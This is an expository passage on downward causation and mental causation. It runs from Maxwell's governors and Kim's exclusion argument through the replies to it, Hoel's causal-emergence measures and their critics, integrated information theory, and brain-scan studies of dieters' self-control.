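At 60 turns a minute this is about 25 centimeters, and at 66 turns it is about 20.5. A 10% increase in speed therefore lifts the balls by over 4 centimeters, easily enough to move a valve.

James Clerk Maxwell analyzed devices that regulate an engine's speed in *On Governors* (1868). With a simple centrifugal governor, a lasting fall in load leaves the engine running slightly fast, because the spinning balls must stay higher to keep the valve partly closed. Maxwell called devices with this limitation *moderators*. A true governor, in his sense, keeps adjusting the engine as long as the speed is wrong.

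He also studied why some governed engines swing between running too fast and too slow. In one type of case, the rate x at which a disturbance grows satisfies x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0, where a, b and c are positive. The disturbance dies away only if ab is greater than c. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the engine settles down, but if lower friction reduces a to 1, the swings grow.

Arguably, one part of the engine governs the rest, rather than the engine governing itself as a whole. Maxwell defined a governor as a part of a machine, and an engineer can change the engine's speed by adjusting that part alone. In this respect the governor resembles the Stoics' commanding part or Lucretius's mind in the chest. It also needs little force, since a small movement of the valve controls all the power of the steam.

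But the governor turns only because the engine turns it, and it can correct the engine's speed only because that speed affects it. Whether its corrections succeed depends on the engine too. The coefficients a, b and c reflect the engine's inertia as well as the governor's friction, so the same governor may steady one engine and make another unstable. It seems best to say that the governor controls the speed, but that stability is a property of the governor and engine together.

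Socrates said that a tuning cannot lead or oppose the things that make it up. A governed engine, however, opposes changes in its own speed using only forces between its parts. This is *feedback*, in which a result of a process acts back on that process. It requires neither emergent laws nor a separate soul. But the engineer, not the engine, chose which speed was best, just as somebody chose the weight that kept the earlier string in tune.

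In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication "cybernetics", after *kybernētēs*, the Greek for helmsman. He chose the name partly in honor of Maxwell's paper on governors, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin. James had thought consciousness must steer the nervous system because it had grown too complex to regulate itself. A governor is purely physical and can do some steering, although holding one speed steady is far simpler than deciding whether to drink.

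### Sperry's wheel

In the 1960s the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry proposed that consciousness controls the brain as a rolling wheel controls its molecules. A wheel rolling downhill carries its molecules along, whatever each would have done by itself. He thought a pattern of brain activity could carry nerve impulses along in the same way, without breaking any law of chemistry.

The wheel's shape does affect how it rolls. A solid disc rolls down a slope with two thirds of the acceleration it would have if it slid without friction, and a thin hoop with half. These ratios hold for any size and any uniform material. If a smith reshaped a disc into a hoop, the same molecules would take longer to reach the bottom.

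*The Material Mind* defends the idea that a property of a whole can be a real cause, even if scientists can reduce it to properties of the parts. On this view, what the property causes depends on the laws that connect it with other properties of the whole. The law about discs and hoops is an example.

But a wheel adds no force of its own. The forces on each molecule from gravity, the ground and neighboring molecules account for its entire path. The wheel's rolling at any moment is the movement of its molecules at that moment, so it cannot also be a separate cause of that movement. Kim later made this a central criticism of downward causation. The wheel's roundness now can still help explain where a molecule will be a second later.

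The wheel is therefore an example of *constraint*, meaning that the arrangement of the parts limits how each can move. A tuned lyre constrains its strings in the same way, and Simmias could have accepted everything the wheel shows. The wheel is less like a ruler than the governor is, because it does not detect that it is going too fast and slow itself down.

### Campbell's termites

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the phrase "downward causation" in a 1974 paper on biological systems. His example was the jaw of a worker termite, whose hinge and muscle attachments make it an efficient lever. Suppose a muscle pulls with a force of 30 millinewtons at 0.2 millimeters from the hinge, and the jaw bites at 0.6 millimeters from it. The bite force is 30 × 0.2/0.6, or 10 millinewtons. If the muscle were attached at 0.3 millimeters, the bite force would be 15 millinewtons.

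If a stronger bite helps a colony to survive and reproduce, the genes for that attachment will spread, and later termites will have proteins in slightly different places. A biologist therefore needs the law of the lever as well as chemistry to explain where the proteins are. Soldier termites are an even better example, because their jaws are so specialized for fighting that workers have to feed them. Such jaws could evolve only in a colony that divides its labor, so the explanation of a soldier's proteins includes facts about termite society.

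The causation here works through *selection*. Ordinary chemistry builds every jaw, and no jaw rearranges its own molecules, but whether a jaw works well affects which jaws chemistry builds in later generations. Campbell acknowledged that the causation looks downward only if one treats many generations as a single moment. Followed through time, it runs from one generation's jaws to the next generation's genes, and then to new jaws.

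Causation by natural selection is too slow to be self-control. It may explain why people have brains that can restrain thirst, but when a thirsty man pushes a cup away, something in him has to restrain his thirst at that moment.

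## The exclusion argument and the replies to it since 1989

Huxley thought that feelings cause nothing, because physical causes in the brain are enough to produce behavior. In 1989 Jaegwon Kim began publishing an argument that raises the same problem for anyone who believes that mental states depend on brain states but are not identical to them. Philosophers call it the exclusion argument because in it the physical cause of an action excludes the mental one.

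### The argument step by step

Suppose a thirsty man is waiting for an operation with a glass of water beside him. His doctor has told him not to drink. He judges that he should obey, decides not to drink, and holds his hand still. Let M be his judgment and M* his decision, and let P and P* be the brain states on which they supervene. The argument that Kim gave in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999) and in later work then runs roughly as follows:

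1. M seems to cause M*.
2. P* is enough for M*. If the man's brain is in P*, he has decided not to drink, whatever happened earlier.
3. So M can cause M* only by causing P*.
4. By physical completeness, P* has a sufficient physical cause, and P is the obvious candidate.
5. M is not identical with P, since a slightly different brain state could have realised the same judgment.
6. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, unless two independent processes happen to converge on it, as when two marksmen's bullets hit someone's heart at once.
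7. M and P are not independent in that way.
8. So M does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause M* either.

P* is enough to keep the muscles of the hand as they are, so the decision contributes nothing to that either.

Kim illustrated the third step with examples. A sculptor can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape and texture, and a bee sting can cause pain only by exciting the right nerves. To bring about any property above the lowest level, you have to bring about the conditions from which it arises. Kim also ruled out a chain in which P causes the judgment M and M then causes P*. P does not cause M, because M exists as soon as P does.

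The rule against two sufficient causes has some common sense behind it. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates it with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders. The courthouse clock booms, the sun rises, and he believes he caused both. He is wrong about the clock because its own wheels were enough to make it strike. But the nerves and muscles of his arm were also enough to move his finger, so by the same rule his decision to point did not move it.

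P is a state of a whole network of nerve cells, including how they connect, not of any single cell. Kim never denied that wholes do things their parts cannot. A one-kilogram vase falling out of a window has effects that no smaller part of it could have. M therefore has to compete as a cause with everything the parts do together, so the exclusion argument does not repeat Socrates' mistake of confusing opposition to one part with opposition to all of them.

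If the argument works for judgments, it may also work for many other causes. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, mentions virologists who blame a spike in infections on people staying indoors and economists who blame the 2007 financial crisis on subprime mortgages. Neither cause is a property studied in physics. Kim tried to limit the argument's scope by allowing that a complex arrangement of particles has new powers. He directed the argument at properties such as consciousness, which may arise from an arrangement but are not themselves arrangements. It isn't obvious whether a mortgage is an arrangement of particles or something that arises from one.

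### Which premise to give up

Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, sorts the main positions by the premise that each of them denies. Applied to the thirsty man, they come out like this:

| Position | What its supporters deny | What keeps the hand still |
|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | The judgment depends on a brain state | A separate soul |
| Eliminativism | There are such things as judgments | Brain states |
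| Epiphenomenalism | The judgment has effects | Brain states, which the judgment only accompanies |
| Reductive physicalism | The judgment differs from the brain state | The judgment, which is a brain state |
| Strong emergentism | Physical completeness | A new power that the judgment brings |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Two sufficient causes must be independent of each other | Both the judgment and the brain state |

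Socrates would need to deny physical completeness as well as the soul's dependence on the body, which is more than the table suggests. Unless he does, he has to accept that his legs have a sufficient physical cause for staying in prison, and would have stayed there without his soul, even if his soul is independent of his body.

Kim himself gave up the claim that M and P are distinct. If the judgment is P, it causes whatever P causes. He saw something paradoxical in this, because a property that reduces to a lower level is no longer a higher-level property. He suggested that "levels" might be levels of description, so a single cause could have both a mental and a physical description. That would preserve explanations like "he kept still because he had decided to", but multiple realisation remains an obstacle to identifying the judgment with P.

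Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu tried to keep part of the mind's influence. They accepted that mental states have no physical effects, but held that one mental state can still cause another, so the man's judgment causes his decision although his decision does not hold his hand still. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, replies with a principle that Kim named after the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God re-creates the universe at every moment. If P* is enough by itself for the decision to exist now, earlier thoughts look as irrelevant to it as the previous frame of a cartoon is to the picture on the screen. Moore thinks basic principles about action can rescue causation between mental states. But a mind that produced only more thoughts could not govern a body. Socrates' opinion of what was best would have led him to further opinions, while purely physical causes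 determined whether his sinews carried him to Megara. Zhong has since given up physical completeness instead.

### Ruling at one moment and over time

Sperry had claimed that a conscious brain controls the nerve impulses that make it up, and Kim asked what it could mean for a whole to act on its own parts. Suppose a whole has property M at noon because its parts are in certain states at noon, and one of those parts is in state A. Could the whole's having M at noon put that part into A at noon?

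Kim argued that a whole cannot use a property M to give one of its parts a property A if the whole has M only when that part has A. He relied on the principle that a thing can use the powers a property gives it only if it already has the property. If the part is still acquiring A, one of the conditions for M is missing, so the whole does not have M and cannot use its powers. If the part already has A, M cannot cause it to acquire A. Kim admitted that someone could reject the principle and accept the circularity, but he found the principle plausible.

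The circle disappears if the effect comes later. Kim gives the example of walking to the kitchen for a drink of water. Ten seconds later, all his limbs and organs are in the kitchen too. The whole man's action affected where his parts were afterwards, and it did not depend on their later positions. Similarly, a governed engine's speed now can determine where its valve will be in a moment, though not where the valve is now.

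In *Emergence and Reflexive Downward*, Symons answers Kim by describing emergent properties in terms of how structure affects the powers of the parts. For example, stretching a string on a frame lets it sound a note. But P already includes the way the parts fit together, so this reply does not yet give M anything to do that P does not.

Given Kim's distinction, Socrates is wrong to infer in the *Phaedo* that a tuning cannot lead its parts because it follows them. The tuning follows the strings at a single moment, whereas leading takes time. The thirsty man's judgment at noon cannot oppose the bodily state that fixes it at noon, but it might still prevent his thirst from moving his hand a second later. A soul could therefore follow the body at every moment and lead it from each moment to the next.

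This is less of a victory for Simmias than it looks, because the exclusion argument applies to effects over time. Two equal tanks of water joined by a pipe make the difficulty clear. One is filled to 2 centimeters and the other to 6, and in each minute both levels move halfway to their average. The average is 4, so after a minute the levels are 3 and 5. It is natural to say that the average, which belongs to the pair, draws each level toward it. But if the levels are a and b, the average is (a + b)/2, and the first tank's next level is

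a′ = ½a + ½ × (a + b)/2 = ¾a + ¼b

With a = 2 and b = 6, this is again 3. The last expression does not contain the average, so the present levels are enough to produce any effect the average seems to have on the later levels.

Socrates could use the exclusion argument to improve his own. He could concede that something can follow its parts at each moment and still lead them over time, but say that a tuning never leads because the strings are always enough to produce the effect. This is close to Aristotle's objection that tunings move nothing. But it would be an awkward argument for Socrates, since physical completeness also counts against a separate soul.

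### The pigeon and the hemlock

Yablo replied in 1992 that a mental state and its brain state need not compete as causes, any more than a color competes with one of its shades. Red is a *determinable*, and crimson is one of its *determinates*, or more specific ways of being red. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things, and only red things, pecks at a crimson patch. The patch's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but we wouldn't conclude that its redness was irrelevant.

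Yablo explains this by treating red as a kind of part of crimson. A battle is part of a war because it takes up less time and space. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his *guzzling* the hemlock in another sense, because guzzling requires everything that drinking requires and something more. He thinks a mental state is part of a brain state in this second sense. Since wholes and their parts don't compete as causes, neither do M and P.

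Yablo adds a reason to prefer the mental cause. One candidate *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. A patch that was red but not crimson would still have made the pigeon peck, so red screens off crimson. He holds that no part of a cause may screen it off, and that the cause must screen off anything it is part of. By this standard, the patch's redness caused the pecking, rather than its exact shade. Similarly, the man's hand would have stayed still if slightly different nerve activity had realised his decision, so the decision is a better candidate than P*.

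This rule compares a state only with its own parts and with larger states that include it. Yablo warns against demanding that a cause beat every possible rival. Socrates' knowledge that the Athenians had condemned him depended partly on what happened in court, so a state entirely inside his head might have kept him in prison just as well. If causes had to beat all such rivals, there would be hardly any causes left. Suppose that, of any two candidates, each has an even and independent chance of screening off the other. A candidate then beats a given rival with a probability of ¼. With n candidates, the chance that every one of them fails is

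(1 − (¼)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

This is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five.

The most obvious objection to Yablo targets his analogy with colors. *Crimson brain, red mind* lists conditions that determinates meet but brain states apparently do not. For example, determinates of the same determinable exclude one another, so nothing can be both crimson and scarlet all over, but a brain might realize the same pain in two ways at once. A shade is also not a determinate of two separate determinables, whereas a single brain state might underlie both a decision and a belief.

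A deeper difference is that being crimson is plainly a way of being red, without any law of nature to connect them, whereas it is far less clear that having certain nerve cells fire is a way of deciding. An epiphenomenalist will say that a law connects the firing to the decision, so the decision is something extra and not part of the firing. Yablo concedes that Huxley would be right if mental states merely depended on neural ones. His reply therefore works only if mental states are related to neural states as red is to crimson, and the pigeon example is not evidence that they are.

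### A smaller set of powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Wilson developed a related idea without relying on colors. They proposed that a mental state has only some of the powers of the brain state that realises it. Suppose P* has the power to hold the man's hand still, to make him say "no, thank you", and to produce a particular trace on a scanner. His decision has the first two powers but not the third, because a slightly different brain state could have realised the same decision and left a different trace. When his hand stays still, the one power at work belongs to both the decision and the brain state. The effect therefore has two causes, but they do not act independently, as two marksmen firing separate bullets would.

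Wilson argues that a property can be distinct from its physical base, and have its own causal profile, because it has fewer powers than its base. She calls this *weak emergence*. Kim had assumed that such a property would need a new power.

In the earlier pair of lyre strings, at 40 and 90 newtons, plucking the lower string makes the upper one ring faintly, and the two together pull with 130 newtons. Two strings at 40 newtons are also a fifth apart if one is two thirds as long as the other. This pair has the same power to ring in sympathy but pulls with only 80 newtons. So the fifth has the power to make a string ring but not the power to pull with 130 newtons. On this account a tuning does move something, contrary to what Aristotle said, but it uses only a power the strings already have.

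Critics such as John Heil and Alyssa Ney think this leaves open whether there is such a further property. "A fifth" might just be a convenient way of picking out some of what the strings do. Wilson agrees that her condition does not rule this out, but says that the burden of proof is on people who reject the appearances. That is a fair defence of believing in decisions, but it leaves decisions with no effects that brain states did not already have, which was Kim's original complaint.

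The epiphenomenalist will also object that a pain shares the powers of its brain state only if we leave out what makes it hurt. Wilson answers that what a mental state feels like is fully included in its powers, because differences in feeling affect what happens. Huxley would have denied that they do, so this answer will not persuade anyone who agrees with him. The reply from powers works best for states such as decisions, which people largely identify by what they lead to.

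*Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends the basic reasoning of Kim's argument, with some adjustments, but argues that it relies on a metaphysics of causal powers that Kim did not acknowledge. If so, someone who thinks of causes differently can resist the argument at an earlier point.

### What makes the difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), start from the thought that a cause makes a difference to its effect. They say that F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

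- in all the closest possible situations in which F is present, G is present;
- in all the closest possible situations in which F is absent, G is absent.

"Closest" means most like the actual situation in the respects that matter. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and cures anyone who takes at least 150. A patient takes 150 and recovers. "A dose above 50" fails the first condition, because 100 would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150" fails the second, because 200 would have worked too. A dose of at least 150 made the difference.

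List and Menzies take their main example from research at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded nerve cells in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers recorded average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. List and Menzies conclude that one intention can have many exact neural realisers. If the monkey had not been in exactly the neural state it was in, it would probably have been in a similar one that realised the same intention, and it would still have reached. So the intention made the difference, rather than the exact neural state, although that state was enough to produce the movement.

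They call this *downward exclusion*, because here the mental cause excludes the physical one. It is not inevitable. Let N1 be the exact brain state that realises the thirsty man's decision, and N2 another state that would have realised it. His hand stays still in N1. What makes the difference depends on the rest:

| Could N2 easily have occurred instead? | Hand in N2 | Hand without the decision | What makes the difference |
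|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Still | Reaches | The decision only |
| Yes | Reaches | Reaches | N1 only |
| No | Reaches | Reaches | Both |

In the second row the decision is not a cause, because a small change in the nerve activity behind it would have let the hand move. List and Menzies think that scientists who study minds or societies usually look for causes of the kind in the first row, whose effects would still occur despite such changes. Experiments must determine whether a particular mental state is a cause of this kind. This improves on earlier discussions, in which both sides usually treated the exclusion principle as a matter for reflection alone.

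The last two rows also show a weakness. They differ only in whether N2 counts as close to the actual situation, yet the decision is a cause in only one of them. In David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself. List and Menzies let other situations be equally close, since otherwise any two things that actually happen would satisfy the first condition. Jäger objects that they do not explain which situations qualify. List and Menzies do say that the answer varies with context and from science to science, but this means that what counts as a cause varies in the same way.

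Jäger also argues that their second condition counts too many things as difference-makers. Suppose experimenters have only a crimson disk and a blue disk, and show the pigeon the crimson one. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So being crimson counts as a difference-maker. Yablo had imagined a Socrates who was such a sloppy drinker that he would not have drunk the hemlock unless he guzzled it. His death then depended on the guzzling, although drinking was enough to kill him. Likewise, if only one brain state could easily have realised a man's decision, both that exact state and the decision would make a difference.

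Jäger proposes asking what would have happened if the disk had been red but not crimson. The pigeon would still have pecked, so the disk's being crimson was not required. This keeps the result that a mental state can be a cause when its exact realiser is not. The proposal also needs a way to exclude artificial properties such as "red or with a worm attached". Otherwise redness would not be required either, because a disk with that property could have a worm attached without being red, and a pigeon that always pecks at worms would still peck at it.

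Kim's more basic objection was that causing an effect means producing it, which is more than the effect's depending on something. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production well enough to support this objection. If production only means being sufficient for an effect, it is too weak, because a man's taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant but does not cause it. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, goes further and argues that Kim's premises do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

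Dependence also has a problem, since two events can depend on each other without either causing the other. *The Material Mind* describes a radio signal that arrives at the same moment at two places, equally far from the station in opposite directions. If it had not reached one, it would not have reached the other, but neither arrival causes the other. List and Menzies can deal with this by forbidding inferences that run back to a common cause. We then imagine blocking the signal at one receiver only, and it still reaches the other, so neither arrival depends on the other.

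But nobody can run the corresponding test on a decision. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* (Beakley, 2002) explains the test with a barometer. Suppose the chance of rain is 75% after a drop in air pressure. Holding the needle up by hand doesn't change that chance, and pushing it down on a fine day makes rain no more likely. The pressure therefore screens off the needle. Testing the thirsty man's decision this way would mean removing the decision while keeping his brain in exactly the same state, which supervenience makes impossible. And if every brain state that realises the decision keeps his hand still, the probability of a still hand is 1 given the decision, the exact brain state, or both, so the statistics provide no ground for excluding either.

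So difference-making shows what someone should change to get a different result, but not that a decision pushes anything. The man's decision controls his hand in one good sense, because a nurse who wants the hand to stay where it is should strengthen that decision, for example by reminding him of the doctor's advice. Preventing one exact pattern of nerve activity would achieve nothing if a similar pattern took its place.

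### Powers that the physical state lacks

Strong emergentists make a stronger claim. Wilson reports that Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong take an emergent property to give a thing causal capacities beyond the sum of those its microstructure gives it directly. On such a view, P alone is not enough to produce P*. The judgment also contributes, so no second sufficient cause competes with it.

Strong emergentism is the only one of the four replies on which a mind depends on the body and also has effects that the body's ordinary physical powers would not have produced. It must deny physical completeness, even if the judgment's new power is only to produce a decision, which is another mental state. The decision needs P*, and if P were already enough for P*, it would also be enough for the decision.

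One objection is that the new power is really just a power of the parts. With the imaginary extra newton between strings tuned a fifth apart, it may be simpler to say that every string has a hidden power to pull harder when another string is tuned a fifth away from it. The extra newton would then belong to the strings, and the tuning would only trigger it. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, accepts something like this. He thinks the parts of an emergent whole have *latent* powers, which don't show in other arrangements, and he finds no problem with such a whole affecting its parts over time.

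Wilson prefers to attribute the power to the whole. She says that P has it only derivatively, as the base of M, and that the power is new because it originates in a nonphysical fundamental interaction. The dispute over whether the extra newton belongs to M or to P may be partly verbal, because both sides predict the same pull from the strings.

The more serious objection is that the extra force strong emergentists need may not exist. Moore lists conservation laws and the successes of neuroscience as the usual evidence for physical completeness. This evidence doesn't rule out exceptions in the brain, but strong emergentists need one every time a decision affects a hand's movement beyond what physical causes do. Chemistry once seemed full of such exceptions, until quantum mechanics explained how atoms bond.

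Wilson concludes that most existing arguments for actual cases of strong emergence fail, though some cases remain possible. The exception is free will, which she thinks we now have good reason to regard as strongly emergent. She wants a theory to respect appearances, including our experience of choosing freely in a way that seems quite unlike the lawful behavior of particles. But that experience alone is weak evidence about physics, because the thirsty man who notices that he has decided not to drink cannot also notice whether his nerve cells had a sufficient physical cause for what they did.

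## Tests in brains and small networks since 2009

The debate about exclusion relies mostly on imagined cases. Since 2009 some researchers have tried to replace these with measurements. A few have calculated how much a small network influences its own future, using both coarse and detailed descriptions of it. Others have scanned people resisting tempting food, or tested patients after surgery that disconnected their brain hemispheres.

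### Effective information

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi compared scales of description with a measure called *effective information*, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains in detail. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and observes what happens next. Effective information is how much the first state tells us, on average, about the second. A switch that turns a bulb on and off has 1 bit, and a dial that sets a bulb to 256 levels of brightness has 8. For a system with n states,

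EI = (1/n) Σ D(effects of state i ‖ average effects of all states)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states, which we can picture as the rooms of a house with a fly in it. Seven rooms are on the ground floor, and each minute a fly there moves to one of the seven at random, possibly the one it is already in. The eighth room is a closed attic, and a fly there stays put. The calculation goes like this:

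1. Release the fly in each room equally often. A minute later, averaged over all the releases, it has a 1/8 chance of being in any given room.
2. A fly released on the ground floor has a 1/7 chance of being in each ground-floor room. This differs only slightly from 1/8, so the starting room gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits.
3. A fly released in the attic is certain to be there, which gives log₂(8), or 3 bits.
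4. The average is (7/8)log₂(8/7) + (1/8)log₂(8), or about 0.54 bits.

If we treat the seven ground-floor rooms as a single state and release the fly on each floor equally often, the starting floor gives 1 bit, because the fly always stays on the same floor. Hoel calls such a gain *causal emergence*.

Hoel argues that effective information can rise at a larger scale because detailed causes can be unreliable. Knowing which ground-floor room the fly is in doesn't help predict which room it will enter next, but its floor predicts its next floor perfectly. He compares the coarser description to a code that sends fewer distinct signals down a noisy line so that all of them arrive intact. Effective information can also rise without randomness if several detailed states have the same effect. In a network of six logic gates, it rises from 2.43 bits to 3 at the best larger scale.

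He concludes that larger scales can have causal influence "above and beyond the microscale", although the microscale fixes everything about them. Unlike Broad, he doesn't need new laws for this. If he is right, a tuning could be fully determined by its strings and still have more causal influence than they do.

### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded with a critical blog post. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, took Hoel and his colleagues to be claiming that scientific reductionism is false. The example of the fly doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because grouping the rooms also changed the experiment. When the experimenter chose between rooms, the fly started in the attic one time in eight. When the experimenter chose between floors, it started there half the time. We can separate the two changes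 by calculating the information for both descriptions under both ways of releasing the fly:

| How the experimenter releases the fly | Eight separate rooms | Two floors |
|---|---|---|
| Each room equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each floor equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The whole gain comes from putting the fly in the attic more often, not from grouping the rooms. In general, a summary of a system's states can't carry more information about what follows than the states themselves do, as long as the experimenter chooses the starting states the same way for both.

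Hoel acknowledges that the choice of scale "warps" the distribution of interventions. He replies that a system may also naturally enter some states more often than others, in a pattern that suits the larger scale. For example, a draft might blow half of all flies into the attic. But then the rooms would carry 1 bit too.

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that Hoel's method can group states with different effects. In another of his eight-state examples, the seven grouped states have different probabilities of leading to each next state, yet grouping them raises effective information from 0.81 bits to 1. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to raising someone's total cholesterol. If one kind of cholesterol harms the heart and another protects it, the result depends on which kind goes up. Applying Hoel's method amounts to assuming an equal mixture of the two, which nothing in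 the body guarantees.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that effective information supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn from their interventions. The fly example fits this view well because someone who can choose only eight rooms at random learns less than someone who chooses floors, although the fly moves the same way in both experiments.

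### Hoel's revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) announced a new version of the theory, partly to answer the complaint about distributions. The published account, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), starts from two familiar ideas. A cause is *sufficient* to the degree that it makes its effect likely, and *necessary* to the degree that the effect is unlikely without it. If a thermostat reads 20°C, the exact arrangement of the air molecules was sufficient for that reading but not necessary, because many other arrangements would have produced it. Hoel thinks the room's temperature better explains the reading.

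For a whole system, he generalizes these ideas to *determinism*, which is high when each state has a predictable effect, and *specificity*, which is high when different states have different effects. Both range from 0 to 1, and a system's score is their sum minus 1. The eight rooms score 0.18 and the two floors score 1. Hoel now credits the rooms with 0.18 and grouping them into floors with the other 0.82, instead of picking one winning scale. He also measures how evenly such gains are spread over the steps from fine to coarse, and calls this *emergent complexity*.

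The new score does survive the old objection. If the fly starts in the attic half the time under both descriptions, the floors still score 1 and the rooms only 0.33. This follows from the arithmetic, because determinism plus specificity minus 1 equals the information a description carries divided by the most that a description with that many states could carry. Both descriptions carry 1 bit, but eight rooms could carry 3 bits and two floors could carry 1. The rooms score lower because distinctions that don't affect the fly's next move raise the maximum without adding information.

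This is a reasonable way to measure how reliable a set of causes is. Someone who wants the fly to be in the attic a minute from now should consider only which floor it is on, much as List and Menzies would advise. But the measure doesn't show that the floor adds any influence. Once we know which room the fly is in, we know the probability of every place it could go next, and learning its floor changes none of those probabilities.

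*Consilience in Causation* provides some support for Hoel. It reports gains at larger scales with more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, and finds effective information the most conservative of those it analyzed. The result therefore does not depend on one formula. However, the measures share building blocks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent tests would be.

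Hoel accepts that the larger scales in his examples reduce to the smaller ones, and that causal emergence disappears if every detailed state has exactly one effect and every effect exactly one cause. Whether physics is ultimately like that is an open question. He argues that only a model of the entire universe could meet this condition, and that nothing would be left outside such a model to intervene on it. This argument may justify looking for causes at larger scales. But Kim's argument was about the complete physical state of a brain, and the new measure does not give a decision any effect that this state lacks.

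A rival theory defines downward causation directly. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) examines what can be predicted about a system's future from a property of the whole but not from its parts taken separately, and applies the idea to simulated flocks and recordings of brain activity. Suppose there are two switches, and the first will be on a second from now exactly when their positions differ now. If all four combinations of positions are equally likely, we can predict the first switch's next position with certainty by knowing whether the two differ, but no better than chance by knowing the position of only one.

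The relation between the switches therefore does something that neither switch does separately, but nothing beyond what both do together, since their two positions determine whether they differ. Socrates' argument about composites had the same ambiguity. A measure that compares the whole with each part in turn can detect downward causation in a system that Simmias would have accepted as a tuning.

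### When many parts count as one thing

Tononi's *integrated information theory* of consciousness holds that a system exists as a single whole only if its causal power can't be reduced to that of its parts. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) gives an early version. To find a system's integrated information, Φ (phi), one divides the system in two, sets one half to random states and measures how much this affects the other half. One then repeats this in the other direction and adds the results. Roughly, Φ is the total for the division where the halves affect each other least.

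If two switches swap positions every second, setting the first determines the next position of the second, which is 1 bit. The reverse is also true, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch keeps its own position instead, Φ is zero because neither switch affects the other. Effective information is 2 bits in both cases, so unlike Φ, it doesn't show whether the switches affect each other.

But in the swapping pair, it detects each switch affecting the other. Neither switch is in charge, and the pair as a whole has no effect on them beyond their effects on each other. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, try to base the case for emergence on greater causal power and not just on better description. Later versions of the theory add a postulate of *exclusion*, by which only the most integrated of several overlapping sets of parts counts as a conscious whole. Hoel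 calls this perhaps the theory's most controversial postulate. It would let a whole brain exclude its own neurons, which reverses Kim's argument, but this result is assumed rather than measured.

In 2014 Aaronson raised the best-known objection to the theory, that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. A large experiment published in 2025, which the theory's supporters helped design, did not find the sustained synchrony they had predicted at the back of the brain.

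The grid is also a problem for using Φ to identify wholes that govern themselves, because the grid would be thoroughly integrated yet have no aims and restrain nothing. Integration is therefore not enough for a mind to rule its body, though it may be necessary.

### Dieters in a scanner

Brain scans bear more directly on restraint of the kind Socrates saw in his thirsty man. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel published a study of people who were dieting but still enjoyed junk food. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, later repeated it and described the procedure:

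1. Lying in a scanner, each participant rated 50 foods for healthiness and, separately, for taste.
2. The researchers picked a reference food that the participant had rated neutral on both.
3. For each of the other foods, the participant chose between eating it and eating the reference food.
4. Afterwards, the participant had to eat whatever they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

A choice required self-control if the food was tasty but unhealthy, or healthy but unappealing. The 2009 study compared 19 people who usually controlled themselves with 18 who did not. In both groups, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, was more active the more the person wanted the food. Its activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

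A second region, which the researchers identified as the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people controlled themselves. They expected the valuation region to be less active when this region was more active, but found only an indirect link through a third region. The third region was less active when the dorsolateral region was more active, and its activity rose and fell with that of the valuation region. They concluded that the dorsolateral region causes activity in the valuation region to reflect long-term goals.

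If so, self-control is one part of the brain governing another, which is not evidence of a whole governing its parts. The Stoics would have recognized this as a legitimate kind of ruling, although they placed the commanding part in the heart.

Scholz and colleagues repeated the study with 80 dieters in the Netherlands. Only six met all the original criteria for self-control, so the researchers relaxed the criteria and got a group of 15. They said yes to 19% of the tasty but unhealthy foods, compared with 73% for the other 65 dieters. The valuation region again tracked what people wanted. It reflected how healthy the foods were in the self-controllers but not in the others. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the 2009 study had not reported a test of that difference.

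The evidence for a controlling region held up less well. In a whole-brain comparison, the self-controllers showed no extra dorsolateral activity when they successfully restrained themselves. The original result reappeared when the researchers used the original method, which picks out the most responsive spot in each person's dorsolateral region. But that method also produced a self-control effect in white matter, the brain's wiring, where they expected none. The result disappeared when they averaged over the whole dorsolateral region.

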